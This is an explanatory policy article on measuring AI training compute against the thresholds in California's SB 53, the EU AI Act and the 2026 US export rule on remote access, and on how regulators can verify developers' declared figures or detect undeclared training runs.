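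California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the same threshold as the 2023 order. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers developers that have used or intend to use that much computation, so a company planning a large run needs an estimate before it has any measurements. SB 53 does not prescribe how to make that estimate.

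### The Commission's 30% margin

Guidelines the European Commission published on July 18, 2025 let developers choose between a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. According to WilmerHale, developers must document how they made the estimate, and it must be accurate to within 30%. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the margin as a percentage of the reported estimate, so if a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure can be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

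A developer's estimate can meet the accuracy requirement and still be on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if it is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside that range, such an estimate is certain to be on the same side of the threshold as the true figure.

Applying the margin to errors from earlier examples shows which ones it tolerates:

| Estimate | True figure compared with the estimate | Within 30%? |
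|---|---|---|
| Beam's published utilization applied to the full rental | 40% lower | No |
| Counter readings that include full recomputation | 25% lower | Yes |
| FP8 training converted with the BF16 peak | 100% higher | No |
| Simple formula for Hu's 8-billion-parameter model | 20% higher | Yes |
| Megatron-LM's faulty formula for the job on 288 chips | 66% lower | No |

Estimates from either method can therefore fall outside the margin. Those based on counter readings stay within it fairly easily if the developer knows the number format. Assuming a utilization is riskier, because a developer that assumes 34% stays within the margin only if the true value is between about 24% and 44%, and several of the pretraining runs discussed earlier were below that range.

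The Commission nevertheless allows a hardware-based estimate to use either achieved or expected utilization. Developers need the second option because they may have to report before training starts. The Act requires them to give notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer typically knows this shortly before the main pretraining run, once it has committed the hardware. Different passages of their study put this moment anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training.

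At that stage, the developer knows the size of its cluster, the expected utilization, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. Suppose it plans to use 8,000 H100s for 40 to 60 days in BF16, at 30–40% utilization:

Lowest: 8,000 × 40 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Highest: 8,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The planned number of parameters and tokens may be enough to tell whether the model will cross the threshold, since an architecture-based count doesn't depend on how fast the cluster turns out to be. The hardware plan alone is not enough, because an estimate based on it relies on expected utilization. After training, the developer can replace that figure with the measured utilization.

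The Commission counts operations equally in every number format, so training the same model on the same data in FP4 instead of BF16 doesn't change the official compute figure, even if the chips finish much sooner. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a shorter chip rental that the developer used less compute.

### Capacity and the US rule on remote access

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. For years, companies from those countries could legally rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant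 to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the restrictions.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

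US export rules calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak throughput, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. They use the peak for dense matrices. For an H100, the two main formats give the same result:

BF16: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

FP8: 1,978 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s. Halving the size of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, and multiplying by the number of bits cancels out that doubling. This largely removes the uncertainty about number format that complicates estimates of operations. One exception is the GB300, whose peak speed triples from FP8 to FP4. Its TPP is therefore 1.5 times as high in FP4, and the highest value counts.

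The 2023 executive order made no such adjustment. It required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but it did not specify a number format. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table compares the two thresholds.

| Threshold | Format | H100s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (2023 order, revoked) | 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,000 |
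| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (2023 order, revoked) | 8-bit | 51,000 | 20,000 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s (2023 order, revoked) | 4-bit | Not supported | 10,000 |
| 12,000,000 TPP (2026 rule) | Any of these | 760 | 300 |

The 2026 rule is meant to limit access to hardware, so its threshold applies whether the customer trains a model, serves one or leaves the chips idle. The threshold includes no period of time, and it is far too low to identify frontier training by itself. Running at their full BF16 speed, 760 H100s would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, and at 34% utilization they would need about 15 months.

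A data center operator can therefore calculate its TPP from its node assignments and chip specifications, without assuming a utilization rate or reading counters. Deciding which chips and customers to include is harder. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster expects the method for adding up capacity to be a key issue in the public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027. The operator also has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which technical data cannot show.

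BIS had already used TPP in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China and Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must show that the total TPP of its exports will not exceed 50% of the TPP it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The applicant can calculate this from sales records and chip specifications alone.

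### Checking a declared figure

A developer can underreport its training compute to avoid the duties that apply above a threshold. The AI Act gives regulators some means of checking, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and lets regulators request this information.

The Commission's guidelines accept either a hardware-based or an architecture-based estimate. Erben and colleagues propose comparing the two, but a regulator who wants to do this has to ask for the estimate it did not receive.

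Energy consumption offers a third estimate. Suppose a developer declares 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 20 GWh for a training run on H100s. Using Epoch AI's figure of about 1,450 watts for each H100 and its share of the other computing equipment, the regulator can estimate the chip time:

20 × 10⁹ ÷ 1,450 ≈ 13.8 million chip-hours

The BF16 ceiling for that time is 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the declared figure implies a utilization of only 10%, which is low enough to justify asking why. The reason may be innocent. For example, the energy figure may include cooling, or many chips may have spent time waiting. The developer also supplied the energy figure, and if the declared compute is false, could have adjusted the energy figure to match it.

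A cloud company's records are more independent. Erben and colleagues consider it technically feasible for regulators to use these records, drawing on work by Heim and colleagues on how to classify a workload and estimate its compute.

The law is a bigger obstacle than the technology. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators authority to obtain this data. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would also need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce its law abroad.

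They suggest a voluntary scheme in the meantime, in which developers ask their cloud company for data to support their declarations. This would help honest developers prove their figures. A dishonest developer could choose not to ask, but this might lead the regulator to look more closely.

### Finding undeclared training runs

None of these checks helps if the regulator doesn't know that a training run took place. Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to find undeclared runs, which require different kinds of evidence:

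| Method | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies identify their largest customers | Theoretical compute from rental records | Unclear legal authority |
| Regulators map large clusters | Capacity, from public reports, chip sales or satellite images | Shows what the owner could do, not what it did |
| Regulators compare models' benchmark scores | Test results, without hardware data | Cannot tell an efficient training method from hidden computation |
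| Employees report violations | Internal records and knowledge | Depends on someone coming forward |
| Chips log their own activity for inspection | Empirical compute | Technology not yet available |

A requirement to identify customers would work much like anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to know who their customers are. The 2023 US order included a narrower version that required US cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and report them to the government.

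Few companies own enough chips to train models above the threshold, and some announce their purchases, which makes clusters easier to map. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at full BF16 speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours. A regulator can conclude from this that Meta is able to train models above the threshold, but can't tell how many it has trained. Erben and colleagues consider satellite surveillance and similar monitoring most appropriate as a last resort, against high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

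The AI Act already gives whistleblowers some protection by applying the EU's existing whistleblower directive to violations of its rules, though regulators may find that compute reporting needs additional measures. An employee can also reveal things that hardware records can't show, such as which of several training runs produced a model.

### Several compute providers, or only one's own

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days in BF16, at 31% utilization, but keeps each compute provider's total low by spending 15 days with each of four providers. Every provider sees the same rate and total:

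Rate: 20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.31 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Total: 6.1 × 10¹⁸ × 15 × 86,400 ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

No single provider's total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model receives 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate as well as the total. At this rate, the customer would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at each provider in 19 days, so each has reason to take notice even though the customer leaves after 15.

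The developer could also use all four providers at once, with 5,000 chips at each for the full 60 days. Each provider would supply the same total computation as before, at a quarter of the rate. The four sites would have to exchange data throughout the training run, which might slow it down and would be visible in the providers' traffic records. A provider could then suspect that its chips were part of a larger run, but could not measure the computation done elsewhere.

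Someone therefore has to add up the records from all the providers. A regulator could do this, but only if the providers report the same customer under the same name and calculate its usage in the same way. If one provider reports an upper limit and another a measured value, the sum is neither an upper limit nor a good estimate of the customer's total usage.

When a developer trains in its own data center, no outside compute provider can contradict its declaration. Many leading developers own large data centers or work closely with a company that does. Erben and colleagues note that a cloud company's data is less valuable as a check on a developer when the two companies are closely integrated.

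Outsiders mostly estimate a developer's computing capacity, which for the largest developers reveals little about any particular model. OpenAI's estimated fleet could reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than an hour, so its capacity doesn't show whether a given training run crossed it. Checking a run would require internal records, an inspection or an employee's report.

### Objections about burden and confidentiality

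Companies may object that compute reporting creates too much work. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal would affect only compute providers with very large AI clusters and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

This reply is weaker for the thresholds governments have chosen. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $7 million, and the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that pace, the cost would be under $4 million after two years. The US remote-access rule also affects fairly small customers. At the $1.95 per hour that Epoch AI used in its estimate for Anthropic, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year. However, calculating TPP takes much less work than measuring a training run, and the EU threshold would be less of a burden if the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP.

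Cloud companies may also refuse to share customer data because it is confidential. A training run's size can reveal a developer's plans, and customers may not trust a cloud company that reports to a government. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates partly because utilization is usually less sensitive than a model's architecture or training data.

Heim and colleagues note that companies in other industries already have similar duties. Airlines keep passenger records and verify identities, some governments require telecommunications companies to retain customer data, and banks must report suspicious transactions. These precedents show that governments can give private companies such a role, but they don't clarify EU regulators' authority, which Erben and colleagues found unclear. EU data protection law also limits what cloud companies may do with personal data.

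Strict rules in one country could also drive customers to compute providers elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential, and acknowledge that foreign governments may hesitate to use US cloud companies that report to the US government. The remote-access rule avoids part of the problem because it applies to the chips wherever they are in the world, but customers could still switch to chips that US export rules do not cover.
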